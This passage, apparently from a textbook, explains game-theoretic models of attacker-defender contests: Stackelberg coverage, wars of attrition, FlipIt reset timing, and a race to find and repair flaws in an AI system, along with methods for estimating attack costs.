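*Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker-Defender Attrition Game* (Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott, 2025) models a contest as a leader-follower game over several rounds. Unlike Lanchester's commanders, both sides choose again after each loss. In each round, the defender announces how likely she is to cover each surviving asset, and the attacker then strikes one. The strike permanently destroys the asset unless it is covered.

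Their main example has three assets and two rounds, and the defender can cover one asset at a time. In each cell of this table, the attacker's payoff comes first:

| | Strike on an uncovered asset | Strike on a covered asset |
|---|---|---|
| **Asset A** | 1, −6 | 0, 5 |
| **Asset B** | 4, −6 | −7, 5 |
| **Asset C** | 4, −1 | −7, 6 |

In a single round, the defender would cover A 38 per cent of the time and B and C 31 per cent each, and the attacker would expect about 0.6 from attacking any of them. With two rounds, in the first she leaves A uncovered, covers B and C 45 per cent of the time each, and leaves the remaining 10 per cent of her capacity unused.

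She does this because the attacker has to strike something in both rounds. If he destroys A first, only B and C remain, she covers each half the time, and he expects to lose 1.5 in the second round. If A survives, he expects to gain 0.6. Destroying A therefore gains him 1 now but lowers his expected second-round result by 2.1, so he would rather it survived. Covering A would make it a safer target for him, so she deters him better by leaving it exposed. She also keeps her spare capacity off B and C, because using it there would make A his best choice and she would lose 6.

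The plan depends on ties breaking in her favour. All three assets are equally attractive to him in the first round, and Iqbal and colleagues assume that he picks C, the one whose loss would harm her least. The plan also depends on his having to attack. If he may skip a round without penalty, the effect disappears, and she covers all three assets about equally and uses her whole capacity. Iqbal and colleagues searched several thousand similar games in which the attacker could hold back and found none where covering an asset made it more attractive. The result may therefore apply to an army already committed to battle, but there is little reason to expect it with poachers, who can choose not to attack.

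## Modelling which side gives up first

In Lanchester's models, forces fight until one side is destroyed, but many sieges, strikes and price wars end sooner, when one side decides that continuing is no longer worthwhile. Game theorists model this decision as a war of attrition, in which, despite the name, neither side damages the other's forces. Each side uses up resources every day it stays in, the side that stays longer takes the prize, and neither recovers what it used.

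### Waiting for the other side to quit

The model comes from biology. Maynard Smith (1974) developed it in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* to explain how animals settle disputes by display. Two animals compete for something worth *V* to each until one retreats, and both use up time and energy while they wait. No fixed waiting time is stable. If every animal gave up after the same time, one that held out slightly longer would always win. If the time and energy used in waiting that long were worth more than half of *V*, an animal that retreated at once would also do better than the rest. The stable strategy is a mixed one, in which an animal's chance of retreating in the next minute is the same however long it has already waited.

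Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, derives the quitting rates for two sides that may differ. Suppose side 1 values the prize at *V*₁ and pays *c*₁ a day, and side 2, if it is still there, quits at a rate of *λ*₂ a day. Staying for a short time d*t* costs side 1 *c*₁d*t* and wins it the prize with probability *λ*₂d*t*. Side 1 is willing to randomise only if the cost equals the expected gain, so

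*λ*₂ = *c*₁/*V*₁ and, in the same way, *λ*₁ = *c*₂/*V*₂

Each side's rate of quitting depends on the *other* side's cost and prize. If both value the prize at 100 and incur a cost of 1 a day, each quits at a rate of 1 per cent a day and the contest lasts 50 days on average. Each side wins half the time and incurs an average cost of 50, so its expected payoff is zero. Maynard Smith defended this result by pointing out that *V*, the value of the prize, measures only the difference between winning and losing. A bird that loses a territory, for example, can usually breed in a worse one.

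Maynard Smith also argued that animals gain nothing by revealing how long they will persist. If announcements settled disputes, every animal would announce that it would never give up. Contests should therefore vary greatly in length, and eventual winners and losers should behave alike until near the end. A study of Siamese fighting fish found both patterns. But the varied lengths are weak evidence that the fish randomise, because differences in hunger or strength could also produce them.

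Both animals would do better to toss a coin and let the loser leave at once, which would give each an average of 50 instead of zero. Maynard Smith showed that any difference both can see, such as which arrived first, can replace the coin, even if it does not affect who would win a long contest. In one experiment, a male baboon watched for 15 minutes as another male formed a bond with a female, and then did not try to take her. When the experimenter later swapped the males' roles, using a different female, the newcomer again held back.

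### Why higher costs seem to help

Now suppose that the prize is worth 100 to both sides, but staying in costs the defender 1 a day and the attacker 2. If neither quits at the outset, the mixed equilibrium is:

| | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost per day** | 1 | 2 |
| **Rate of quitting per day** | 2% | 1% |
| **Chance of winning** | 33% | 67% |
| **Average spending** | 33 | 67 |
| **Expected payoff** | 0 | 0 |

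The attacker, whose cost is higher, wins two times in three. Because of that higher cost, he will wait only if the defender is more likely to quit each day. Her own cost doesn't affect how likely she is to quit, just as a heavier fine didn't change how often the factory in the inspection game dumped its waste. If sanctions doubled his cost again, to 4 a day, he would win four times in five.

Few theorists accept this as a prediction. Levin calls it "a bit odd" and thinks it may be more realistic for the weaker side to drop out immediately. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, calls the equilibrium "quirky" and cites the same objection from Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson. The defender has no reason of her own to quit at 2 per cent a day, because she expects the same payoff whenever she quits. She quits at that rate in equilibrium only because it keeps the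 attacker indifferent.

The game also has other equilibria. In one, the attacker quits at once because he expects the defender never to quit, and in another the roles are reversed. The costs alone do not determine which equilibrium the two sides will follow, so the modeller needs another reason to choose one.

### Doubt about whether the other side will ever quit

One such reason is uncertainty about the rival's resolve. Fudenberg and Tirole (1986), in *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly*, studied two firms in a market, each knowing its own costs but not the other's. The longer a rival stays, the more likely it is to have low costs, so each firm grows more pessimistic. Fudenberg and Tirole assumed that a firm's costs might be low enough for it to stay forever whatever its rival did, which leaves the game with only one equilibrium.

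Levin works out a simpler version, in which both sides' costs are known but each side has a small chance of being a stubborn type that never quits. Suppose that chance is 1 per cent for each side in the unequal example. Once a side that is still fighting could only be the stubborn type, an ordinary opponent has no reason to keep waiting, so both sides must reach that point at the same time. The defender, quitting at a rate of 2 per cent a day, reaches it after 230 days. The attacker, at 1 per cent a day, would take 461 days. For both to reach it on day 230, the attacker must quit at the very start with probability 90 per cent.

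In general, if *z*_a and *z*_d are the chances that the attacker and the defender will never quit, and *r*_a and *r*_d are their daily costs divided by the prize, he quits at the start with probability

1 − *z*_a ÷ *z*_d^(*r*_d/*r*_a)

If this is negative, the defender is the one who may quit at the start. In the unequal example the formula gives:

| Chance that each side will never quit | Attacker quits at once | Attacker wins |
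|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 68% | 20% |
| **1%** | 90% | 7% |
| **0.1%** | 97% | 2% |

Even a slight doubt therefore restores the advantage of the side with lower costs, and that advantage becomes more complete as the doubt shrinks. But a difference in reputation can outweigh it. Suppose the defender thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the attacker will never quit, while the attacker thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that the defender never will. The defender then has a 75 per cent chance of quitting at once, even though waiting costs the attacker twice as much.

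It can thus be worth spending resources on a reputation for resolve, especially for a side that expects several fights. In *All-in Fighting*, Barbieri and Serena model a series of battles in which some players may be locked into fighting with everything they have. Ordinary players imitate them in the early battles to intimidate later rivals. A player profits from this only if nobody else has the same reputation, so the struggle to be the only player with it can itself become a war of attrition.

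Myatt's model separates real strength from perceived strength. Each side knows how much it values the prize, but its opponent knows only the range of possible values and their odds. If those odds make one side look clearly weaker, it almost always quits at the start, even when it actually values the prize more. This result holds only when the chance that a side never quits is very small. When that chance is larger, the weaker-looking side quits quickly but not instantly, and sides that look nearly equal still fight.

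Myatt (2025), in *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition*, finds that greater uncertainty about a side's resolve tends to strengthen that side. Which side is stronger depends on the upper end of the range of resolve each might have, because an opponent deciding whether to wait is mainly concerned with how determined the other side might be. A defender could therefore weaken her position by proving that her resolve is only average.

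Uncertainty about valuations does not always produce a single prediction. Suppose each side's valuation is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and each side loses 1 for each day the contest lasts. In the equilibrium where both follow the same rule, a side that values the prize at 20 quits after about 2 days, one that values it at 50 after 19 days, and one that values it at 90 after 140 days, so the side that values the prize more always wins. But Nalebuff and Riley (1985) showed that games of this kind generally have a range of other equilibria, in which one side would hold out longer than the other even if both valued the prize equally.

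Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026), in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, examined two common remedies for multiple equilibria. One adds a small chance that a side never quits. The other charges the winner for part of the time it had planned to stay. They proved that the two are mathematically equivalent and concluded that they leave a single equilibrium only if valuations have an upper limit. Yet they also report that Myatt obtains a single equilibrium for general distributions with the same remedies, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. A modeller can avoid the problem by setting an upper limit on valuations.

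### When both sides know who will run out first

So far, either side could keep fighting for as long as it liked. Suppose instead that the defender has 100 units and the attacker has 50, as in the standard example, but they contest a single prize. Each side uses one unit a day and keeps any it does not use. The attacker can last only 50 days, so if both sides know this, it should quit on the first day.

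Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky (2006), in *Jump Bidding and Budget Constraints in All-Pay Auctions and Wars of Attrition*, prove that the side with the larger budget wins at once, however much each side values the prize. Leininger had published very similar results in 1991. Suppose each day costs each side one unit, the attacker has 50 units and the defender has more, and the prize is worth 40 to the attacker and 10 to the defender. The defender would not pay 50 units to outlast the attacker. But once he is down to 8 units, outlasting him costs her less than 10, so she will certainly stay and he should quit. Eight days earlier, she can foresee that he will quit when he reaches 8, so she needs to pay for only about eight more days and stays then too. The same reasoning works back to the first day.

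The answer changes if either side can commit a large amount at once. If the attacker puts in 11 units on the first day, the defender will not match him, because the prize is worth only 10 to her. Dekel and colleagues found that each side's strength then usually depends on the smaller of its budget and its valuation. His is 40 and hers is 10, so he wins despite having half her budget. When the numbers are closer, the result can also depend on who moves first.

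In either version, the loser gives up almost immediately. If a poorer side fights on for months, something other than the known budgets must explain it.

The budgets may be private. In *Resource inequality in the war of attrition*, Huangfu, Ghosh and Liu (2023) found that when they are, sides with more resources always fight, while sides with fewer may keep fighting to look rich until their money runs out. Unions have a similar reason to advertise large strike funds before wage talks. A wider gap in resources can make such a contest either longer or shorter. In *Wars of Attrition with Endogenously Determined Budget Constraints*, Foster (2018) lets each side choose its budget before the contest begins. When the two sides are alike, they choose their budgets at random and plan to spend all of them, so neither can be sure beforehand who will run out first.

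Outside support also makes a budget uncertain, since a side that may find a backer has no fixed date when its resources run out. *Taking Sides in Wars of Attrition* (Powell, 2017) adds a third party that cares who wins but also wants to be on the winning side. Powell found a "boomerang" effect that makes the third party's choice hard to predict and coalitions unstable.

Unequal stakes explain less. They can let the poorer side win, as in the example with large commitments, but the contest is still short if both sides know the stakes. It can last longer if the richer side underestimates how much its opponent cares.

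### A series of battles

Many contests consist of separate battles, and each side can decide after each one how hard to fight the next. *Colonel Blotto's Tug of War* (Klumpp, 2021) reviews the main models. In an early one, published by Christopher Harris and John Vickers in 1987, a side wins once it is a set number of battles ahead. The leading side makes more effort than the trailing side, whose effort falls as the lead grows.

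The reason is easiest to see in a best-of-three contest, which Klumpp and Mattias Polborn studied in 2006 as part of a more general model. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to both sides, effort costs 1 per unit, and the lottery rule decides each battle. If each side has won once, each spends 25 on the last battle and expects a payoff of 25. In the second battle, the winner of the first has 75 at stake, because he takes the prize of 100 if he wins and faces a last battle worth 25 to him if he loses. The other side has 25 at stake, because she can gain only the right to fight that last battle. He therefore spends 14.1 to her 4.7 and wins the second battle three times in four.

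Konrad and Kovenock (2009) analysed the same kind of contest under the highest-bid rule, where the effect is stronger. If the two sides are even going into the last battle, together they spend as much on it as the prize is worth, so neither gains anything from reaching it. A side that has lost the first battle therefore has no reason to contest the second.

Discouragement depends on effort having other uses. In a 2019 model by Klumpp, Konrad and Solomon, both sides have fixed budgets and unspent units are worthless. Each side divides what it has left evenly among the battles that may remain, whatever the score. For evenly matched sides, the three models give:

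| | Lottery rule, costly effort | Highest-bid rule, costly effort | Lottery rule, fixed budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First battle** | 16.4 each | 50 each on average | A third of each budget |
| **Second battle** | Leader 14.1, other side 4.7 | Almost nothing | A third of each budget |
| **Third battle, if needed** | 25 each | Not reached | A third of each budget |
| **Chance that the first winner takes the contest** | 87.5% | 100% | 75% |

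The 75 per cent in the last column comes only from needing one more win instead of two. With the unequal budgets of the standard example, the defender wins each battle two times in three and the contest 74 per cent of the time. If she loses the first battle, her chance of winning the contest falls to 44 per cent, but she fights the second as hard as if she had won the first.

Discouragement also disappears when, as in a 2015 model by Fu, Lu and Pan, different people fight each battle and bear only the burden of their own effort. The second battle then matters equally to both sides, because neither of the people fighting it will have to fight the third. If the members of each team are alike, a team's chance of winning a battle does not depend on the score. An army whose commanders each care mainly about their own losses may therefore recover from an early defeat more easily than one with a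 single commander who weighs the losses from every battle.

A side that is behind may also fight hard to delay a penalty for losing. Gelder showed in 2014 that this can produce a "last stand". Agastya and McAfee had earlier found a similar motive in a tug of war, but they also found that both sides may stop fighting for good before either has won.

People in experiments depart from these models in different directions. Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2007), in *Less fighting than expected*, compared contests under the highest-bid rule with wars of attrition. Under the highest-bid rule, people bid more than the theory predicts, as they had in many earlier studies, but in the wars of attrition they gave up sooner than it predicts.

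If people overspend in the same way in a series of battles, a side that has lost the first one will put more effort into continuing than predicted in the table. This matters most under the highest-bid rule, where the predicted effort in the second battle is almost zero, so even a little extra effort from the losing side would turn an easy win for its opponent into a real contest.

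## Modelling repeated break-ins and repairs

Many contests over computers have no final winner, unlike a war of attrition, which ends when one side leaves. An intruder who steals a password keeps his access until the owner changes the password, and he can then steal the new one. The owner may never learn that he was there. In such a contest, each side cares about how much of the time it has control and what that control costs.

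Van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, turned this situation into a game. The defender and the attacker each have a button and a light. Pressing the button costs a fixed amount and always gives control to the player who pressed it. The light flashes if control changed hands. Between presses, neither player knows who is in control. A press by the defender might stand for changing a password or reinstalling a server's software, and a press by the attacker for another break-in. Each player's payoff is

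payoff = share of time in control − *kα*

where *k* is the cost of a move, measured in days of control, and *α* is the number of moves per day.

### How much control a faster rate gives

Suppose that both sides move at regular intervals, each starting at a random point, and that one moves faster than the other. In the gap between two of the faster side's moves, the slower side moves at most once, with probability *α*_slow/*α*_fast. Its move is equally likely to come at any point in the gap, so it then holds control for half the gap on average. Its overall share of control is therefore

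*α*_slow ÷ (2*α*_fast)

If one side moves twice as often as the other, it has control 75 per cent of the time and the slower side 25 per cent.

Now suppose that both sides move at random times, each as likely to move at one moment as at any other. Whoever moved last is in control. If one side moves twice as often as the other, it will have made the last move two times in three, so it has control 67 per cent of the time. In general, each side's share of control equals its share of the moves.

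These are the shares of sites that the defender kept in the standard example, under the highest-bid rule and the lottery rule respectively. They match because the games work in similar ways. At any moment, the side that moved more recently has control, however small the difference. With regular moves, the time since a side's last move is equally likely to be anything up to its full interval, much like the evenly spread random amounts in the Colonel Blotto game. With random moves, each move works like a lottery ticket.

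The two sides can also use different kinds of timing. If the defender moves twice as often as the attacker, the formulas of van Dijk and colleagues give her these shares of control:

| | Attacker moves regularly | Attacker moves at random times |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender moves regularly** | 75% | 79% |
| **Defender moves at random times** | 57% | 67% |

Van Dijk and colleagues proved that each side does best at any given rate by moving regularly, whatever the other does. A player who moves at random sometimes moves twice in quick succession, which wastes the second move, and at other times leaves long gaps. The result holds if neither side learns anything about the other's timing and each draws the intervals between its moves independently from a fixed distribution.

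### Making the attacker give up

Suppose a reset costs the defender as much as one day of control is worth to her, and a break-in costs the attacker as much as two days are worth to him. If they choose their rates at the same time, in equilibrium she resets every four days and he breaks in every eight. She has control 75 per cent of the time, and her resets cost her a quarter of a day's control per day, so her payoff is 0.5. He has control 25 per cent of the time, but his break-ins cost him as much as that control is worth, so his payoff is zero. If their moves cost the same, each has control half the time and both payoffs are zero.

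If the defender resets every four days, a break-in at a random moment gives the attacker two days of control on average, which equals its cost to him. If she resets more often, he loses on average with each break-in and should quit. In general, an attacker who cannot observe the defender's moves should quit if she moves regularly at a rate above 1/(2*k*), where *k* is his cost per move.

A defender who can commit to a reset rate before the attacker chooses his, as in a leader-follower game, should therefore reset slightly more often than every four days. The attacker then stays away, and her payoff rises to about 0.75. Van Dijk and colleagues found that deterring him is her best plan unless her moves cost more than about 1.87 times as much as his.

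The threshold doubles if the attacker learns, each time he breaks in, when she last reset. He can then predict every regular reset and break in immediately afterwards. If she resets every three days, he has control nearly all the time, and his break-ins cost him the equivalent of two days' control in every three. He quits only if a break-in costs more than control for the whole gap between resets is worth to him, so she has to reset at a rate above 1/*k*, or more than once every two days.

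Random timing takes away his ability to predict. The best timing that van Dijk and colleagues found in simulations was a fixed wait after each reset followed by a random one. The defender then wastes few resets, but he still cannot tell when the next will come. With the costs above, the results are:

| What the attacker learns | Timing of resets | Average gap | Defender's share of control | Defender's payoff |
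|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | Regular | 4 days | 75% | 0.50 |
| **Her rate, in advance** | Regular | Just under 4 days | 100% | 0.75 |
| **Her last reset, at each break-in** | Regular | Just under 2 days | 100% | 0.50 |
| **Her last reset, at each break-in** | Random | 2 days | 100% | 0.50 |
| **Her last reset, at each break-in** | 2.4 days, then a random wait | 3.6 days | 100% | 0.72 |

If both sides' moves cost the same, the defender's payoff against this attacker is at most zero with regular resets and 0.13 with purely random ones.

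These results assume that the attacker must carry out a full break-in to find out when the defender last moved. Van Dijk and colleagues point out that someone with a stolen password can test it by trying to log in. If such checks are free, he can break in again straight after every reset, however unpredictable its timing, and he will quit only if the average gap between resets is shorter than two days. Random timing is therefore much less useful for passwords than the table suggests.

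How fast the defender has to move depends only on the attacker's costs, but she can keep up that pace only if her own costs are low enough. Van Dijk and colleagues see great potential in virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software that an owner can rebuild from a clean copy at low cost. Rebuilding often makes sense only if the attacker wants continuing access, for example to read messages as they arrive. An attacker who copies a whole database in one visit still has the copy after the machine is rebuilt.

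### How people play

Nochenson and Grossklags (2013), in *A Behavioral Investigation of the FlipIt Game*, recruited 310 people online to play against a computer that moved at regular intervals of one to five seconds. Each person played a practice round and five paid rounds of 20 seconds. The best reply was to move just after each of the computer's moves. The average bonus was 58 cents, while a player who tied every paid round would have earned 50 cents.

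Six groups of players received different amounts of information about the computer's timing. Players generally did better with more information, and they improved with practice. In a regression, each further round raised a 30-year-old's earnings by about 0.7 cents in the group that knew both the computer's interval and its starting time, but by only 0.1 cents in the group that knew neither. The regression left out rounds in which players earned nothing, so we can learn little from it about the worst play.

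The experiment shows that people can learn to exploit a regular rhythm, especially if someone describes it to them. It doesn't show whether they would settle on the equilibrium rates, because the computer never adapted to them. Basak, Cerny and colleagues (2018), in *An Initial Study of Targeted Personality Models in the FlipIt Game*, examined individual differences in play to help defenders predict different types of attacker.

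Van Dijk and colleagues left open the general question of how a player should adapt to an opponent. *QFlip* (2019) has a program learn this by trial and error. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) keeps the regular timing but adds insiders to the contest.

### Several machines and a limited budget

*FlipThem* extends the game to several resources. According to *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024), a player must take all of the resources in one version and only one in another. If the attacker needs only one, the defender has a weakest-link objective.

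Zhang, Zheng and Shroff (2015), in *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources*, model a contest over several separate machines. The defender can make a limited number of resets a day across all the machines, and the attacker can attack a limited number of machines at once on average. Each attack takes time, and resetting a machine stops any attack in progress on it. The attacker sees every reset, but the defender sees none of the attacker's moves.

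When the defender's timing is predictable, the attacker should attack a machine immediately after a reset or leave it alone until the next one, because waiting only shortens the time he controls it. If he attacks with the same probability after every reset, the defender's best response is to reset each machine at regular intervals, and attacking with that probability is in turn a best response to her resets.

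A reset protects a machine for as long as the next attack takes. If an attack is certain, the defender gains the machine's value per day times the length of the attack in days, minus the cost of the reset. She should prioritize the machines where this gain is largest. With a limited budget, she may never reset the others, which then stay under the attacker's control. These may include a valuable machine that he can retake in minutes.

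The game can have several equilibria. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, two machines are each worth 1 a day:

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| **Length of an attack** | 2 days | 1 day |
| **Cost of an attack** | 1 | 3.5 |
| **Cost of a reset** | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The defender has two machines, A and B, and can reset one of them every three days. The attacker can spend a fifth of his time attacking. In one equilibrium, the defender resets each machine every six days, and her losses and costs total 1.02 a day. In others, she uses every reset on A, and her losses and costs total between 1.13 and 1.17 a day.

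The defender gains much more from committing to a schedule first than from reaching the better equilibrium. If she announces an almost even schedule with slightly more resets for B, the attacker's best response is to spend all his time on A. Each attack on A takes him twice as long, so he makes fewer attacks, and her total falls to about 0.57. This works only if she is committed to the schedule, as with the town's police patrol.

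With more realistic rules, exact solutions soon become impractical. In *HackAttack*, Ferragut, Brady and colleagues (2016) simulated two attackers competing for ten computers over 20 rounds, with hidden moves and different break-in tools. They compared programs that planned several moves ahead. Some assumed the opponent would move at random, and others planned as if the opponent would do nothing. When uncertainty was extreme, ignoring the opponent often worked better. Few real opponents move at random, so this result is a reason not to rely on a poor model of an opponent, but it does not show that a good model would be useless.

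### A race to find a flaw

In FlipIt, the attacker can break in again as often as he is willing to spend the resources. But if he needs a particular flaw to get in, the defender may be able to remove it permanently. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models a race to find such a flaw. The model is motivated by AI security, but its equations fit any flaw that one side wants to use and the other wants to repair.

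The defender first chooses two rates. Before a break-in, she finds and removes the flaw at rate *m*. After one, she repairs it at rate *μ*, so the attacker's access lasts 1/*μ* on average. The attacker sees both rates and chooses a search effort *a*. He then finds the flaw at rate *ra*, where *r* is his productivity, and pays *c* for each unit of effort. He gets in first with probability

*p* = *ra* ÷ (*ra* + *m*)

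This is the lottery rule, with rates of search in place of units of effort. If access is worth *v* to him per unit of time and costs the defender *L*, the payoffs are

attacker: *pv*/*μ* − *ca*

defender: −*pL*/*μ* − the cost of raising *m* and *μ*

He should add effort until the last unit gains only what it costs:

*vrm* ÷ [*μ*(*ra* + *m*)²] = *c*

Writing *θ* for *vr*/*c*, his best response is

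*a* = [√(*θm*/*μ*) − *m*] ÷ *r*

and the chance of a break-in is

*p* = 1 − √(*mμ*/*θ*)

The deterrence threshold is *mμ* = *θ*. At or above it, the attacker does best to make no effort, because even his first unit of effort, which is the most productive, gains him no more than it costs. Under the lottery rule, neither side gives up when both choose at the same time, but here the defender's rates are already in place when the attacker decides.

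Majumdar and Chavan's baseline sets *m*, *μ*, *r* and *c* to 1, *v* to 4 and *L* to 8, so *θ* is 4. The results are:

| | Attacker's effort | Chance of a break-in | Average time in his hands | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 1.00 | 50% | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| **Discovery rate doubled** | 0.83 | 29% | 0.29 | 2.3 |
| **Repair rate doubled** | 0.41 | 29% | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| **Both doubled** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

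The times in the table are averages over all races, including those the defender wins. Doubling either rate alone reduces the chance of a break-in by the same amount, but faster repair also shortens the break-ins that still happen. Repair discourages the attacker because access that won't last is worth less effort.

This assumes that the value of access grows steadily with time. If the attacker can take everything he wants in the first hour, repairing the flaw in a day instead of a week will hardly discourage him. The model also assumes that his effort does not erode the defences and that he knows both rates before he starts. Majumdar and Chavan chose their numbers for illustration, so the 50 per cent is not an estimate of any real risk.

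### When full deterrence costs too much

Doubling both rates stops the attacks, but the defender has to pay for it. Suppose each unit added to the discovery rate costs 1.5 and each unit added to the repair rate costs 2. Starting from the baseline, her options include:

| | Discovery rate | Repair rate | Spending | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No new spending** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
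| **Cheapest full deterrence** | 2.31 | 1.73 | 3.43 | 0 | 3.43 |
| **Lowest total** | 1.09 | 1.63 | 1.40 | 1.63 | 3.03 |

Full deterrence is better for the defender than doing nothing, but accepting a one-in-three chance of a break-in is better still. Close to the threshold, the attacker makes very little effort, so there is little loss left to prevent. Another unit of discovery there would save the defender only about 1 and cost 1.5, so she should stop earlier, like Gordon and Loeb's firm.

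If *κ* is the cost of a unit of discovery, *η* the cost of a unit of repair and *m*₀ the discovery rate she starts with, Majumdar and Chavan proved that full deterrence is her best plan only if

*κ* ≤ *L*/(2*θ*) or *η* ≤ *Lm*₀²/(2*θ*²)

If the defender's starting rates do not already deter the attacker, deterrence is justified at the baseline values only if discovery costs no more than 1 per unit or repair no more than 0.25. A defender with more to lose should be more willing to pay for deterrence. Deterrence is harder to justify against an attacker who values access more or has lower search costs.

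A defender who does not deter the attacker can still gain a great deal from faster repair. In another example, the attacker's effort costs only 0.25 per unit, discovery costs 0.6 and repair costs 1.2. If the defender can buy only discovery, she raises the discovery rate to 2.78. If she can buy both, she chooses rates of 1.21 for discovery and 2.30 for repair. Buying both reduces the average time under the attacker's control from 0.58 to 0.25, but an organisation that only counted break-ins would miss this improvement, because the chance of a break-in is 58 per cent either way.

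### Finite and growing sets of flaws

The race concerns a single flaw, but most systems have many. Majumdar and Chavan also asked whether repeated testing can eventually close them all. It can for a finite set of flaws if every remaining flaw has at least some fixed chance *ε* of being found in each round of testing, every repair works, and later updates do not undo the repairs.

The proof is short. A given flaw survives *t* rounds with probability at most (1 − *ε*)^*t*. The chance that at least one of *N* flaws survives is no more than the sum of their separate chances, which is at most

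*N*(1 − *ε*)^*t*

This falls towards zero as *t* grows. With 1,000 flaws and a 1 per cent chance of finding each one in a round of testing, after about 1,150 rounds we can be 99 per cent sure that none remains. With 10,000 flaws, this takes only about 1,380 rounds, because each round can find any number of flaws.

When testers find flaws one at a time, repairing a cause that several flaws share helps greatly. Suppose 1,000 flaws fall into 100 families of ten, and each round tests one flaw at random. Closing all of them by repairing one flaw at a time takes about 7,500 rounds on average, mostly because later rounds keep hitting flaws that are already closed. If each repair closes a whole family, it takes about 520.

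All three conditions can fail in practice. If testers lose interest in an obscure part of the system, their chance of finding a flaw there may shrink too quickly to guarantee that they ever find it. For example, if the chance is 10 per cent in the first round and halves each round after that, there is an 81 per cent chance that they never find the flaw. A new update can also reopen an old flaw. Majumdar and Chavan recommend keeping every known attack and testing each update against the whole collection. For a filter that blocks harmful inputs, the collection should include harmless inputs too, since otherwise a filter that blocked everything would pass.

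The result changes if new flaws keep appearing. For instance, when an AI system starts accepting longer inputs, attacks that would not fit into shorter ones become possible. Under similar conditions, each flaw still gets a lasting repair eventually, but at least one may always be open. Suppose one new flaw appears every day and each takes three days to find and repair. After the first few days, about three flaws will be open at any time. Hiring more testers might cut the time to find and repair each flaw to one day, but one flaw would still be open at any time.

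## Estimating costs and judging whether attack or defence has the advantage

Majumdar and Chavan chose their costs for illustration, so a defender using their model has to replace them with estimates. She can look up most of her own costs, but has to infer the attacker's from market prices, expert judgement and his past behaviour. Many analysts then reduce the estimates to a single ratio that shows whether attack or defence is cheaper.

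### Adding up what each side pays

The most direct method is to list and price what each side has to buy. *Offense-defense balance in cyberspace* (Malone, 2012) does this for computer networks. The defender pays for firewalls, intrusion detection, antivirus software, encryption and staff. The attacker pays for computers, software, networks of hijacked machines and staff. At these prices, the defender spends $1.32 for every dollar the attacker spends. When Malone compared all attackers with all defenders, the figure rose to $131.

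The hundredfold difference comes from whose spending is counted. A firewall is used against many attackers over its life, so counting its full price against one of them makes defence look too expensive. An attacker may also reuse tools against many targets. For most models, the analyst needs the cost of one more unit of effort, which neither side's total spending shows.

Market prices help estimate the cost of items that attackers trade, such as stolen passwords and undisclosed software flaws. The price of a flaw already includes the labour of finding it, but not the work of using it. A seller's asking price may be higher than what anyone pays. Market prices also overstate the cost to an attacker who already has the tool, such as the state agency RAND described that had a way into the Chrome browser.

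### Asking experts and modelling the opponent's reasoning

When nobody sells an item, analysts ask experts to estimate its cost. Careful analysts ask for ranges as well as best guesses. They also test the experts on questions with known answers, so that they can give more weight to the estimates of those who do better.

As with different types of attacker, averaging experts' estimates too early can hide a danger. Suppose an attacker knows his chance of success and will try only if it is above 30 per cent. Two experts estimate that chance at 10 and 40 per cent. A model that uses the average, 25 per cent, predicts no attack. The analyst should instead run the model with each estimate and average the results, which gives a 20 per cent chance of a breach if each expert is equally likely to be right.

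In adversarial risk analysis, the defender assigns probabilities to what the attacker might want, works out the attacker's best choice in each case, and uses these to calculate the probability of each attack. She then picks the defence with the best expected result. Unlike finding an equilibrium, this doesn't require the two sides to know each other's payoffs.

Suppose an attempt costs the attacker 10, and the defender thinks the prize could be worth anything from 0 to 100 to him, with every value equally likely. If he has a 40 per cent chance of success, he attacks whenever he values the prize above 25, so the chance of a breach is 75 per cent of 40 per cent, or 30 per cent. A better lock would cut his chance of success to 16 per cent. The forecast then depends on the method:

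| Method | Chance of a breach with the better lock |
|---|---|
| **Fixed hazard: he attacks as often as before** | 12% |
| **One attacker who values the prize at the average, 50** | 0 |
| **Adversarial risk analysis** | 6% |

The defender can also put probabilities on how far ahead the opponent thinks. In the two-door example, a thief who expects the guard to choose at random tries door A, while a thief who expects her to foresee this tries B. If she thinks 60 per cent of thieves are the first kind, she should always stand at A and expect to lose 0.4 a night, compared with 0.75 in equilibrium. But the gain depends on her guess about thieves, because she loses 1 a night if they all think the extra step ahead.

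### Learning from what attackers did before

An attacker's past choices can narrow estimates of how much it values success. Suppose a group attacks a site when an attempt costs it 10 and has a 20 per cent chance of success. If it was choosing sensibly, success must be worth at least 50 to it. If it stops attacking when new guards halve that chance, success is apparently worth no more than 100.

The upper limit holds only if the group had no other worthwhile option. If it left for another target with an expected payoff of 5, it could value the first site at up to 150. An analyst therefore needs to know how attackers respond to defences as well as whether they keep attacking.

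*Adaptation by Intelligent Adversaries to Defensive Measures* (Jackson, Frelinger and colleagues, 2018), a study listed by RAND, sets out how attackers can respond to a defence. They can switch tactics or targets, hide from the defence, get round it without moving elsewhere, attack it directly, put up with its effects or reorganise. To estimate which responses al-Qaida and associated groups preferred, Jackson and colleagues used historical records of how the groups had responded to earlier defences. They also coded posts from jihadist internet boards and a small selection of seized documents for signs of what drove the groups' decisions.

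The record of past responses shows real decisions, but a group that never attacked a defence directly may have lacked the means to do so. The posts and documents may reveal aims not yet seen in any attack, but people who write on message boards are often not the people who plan attacks, and Jackson and colleagues used whatever material was easy to obtain. Agreement between the two kinds of evidence would be more convincing than either alone.

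### The offence-defence balance

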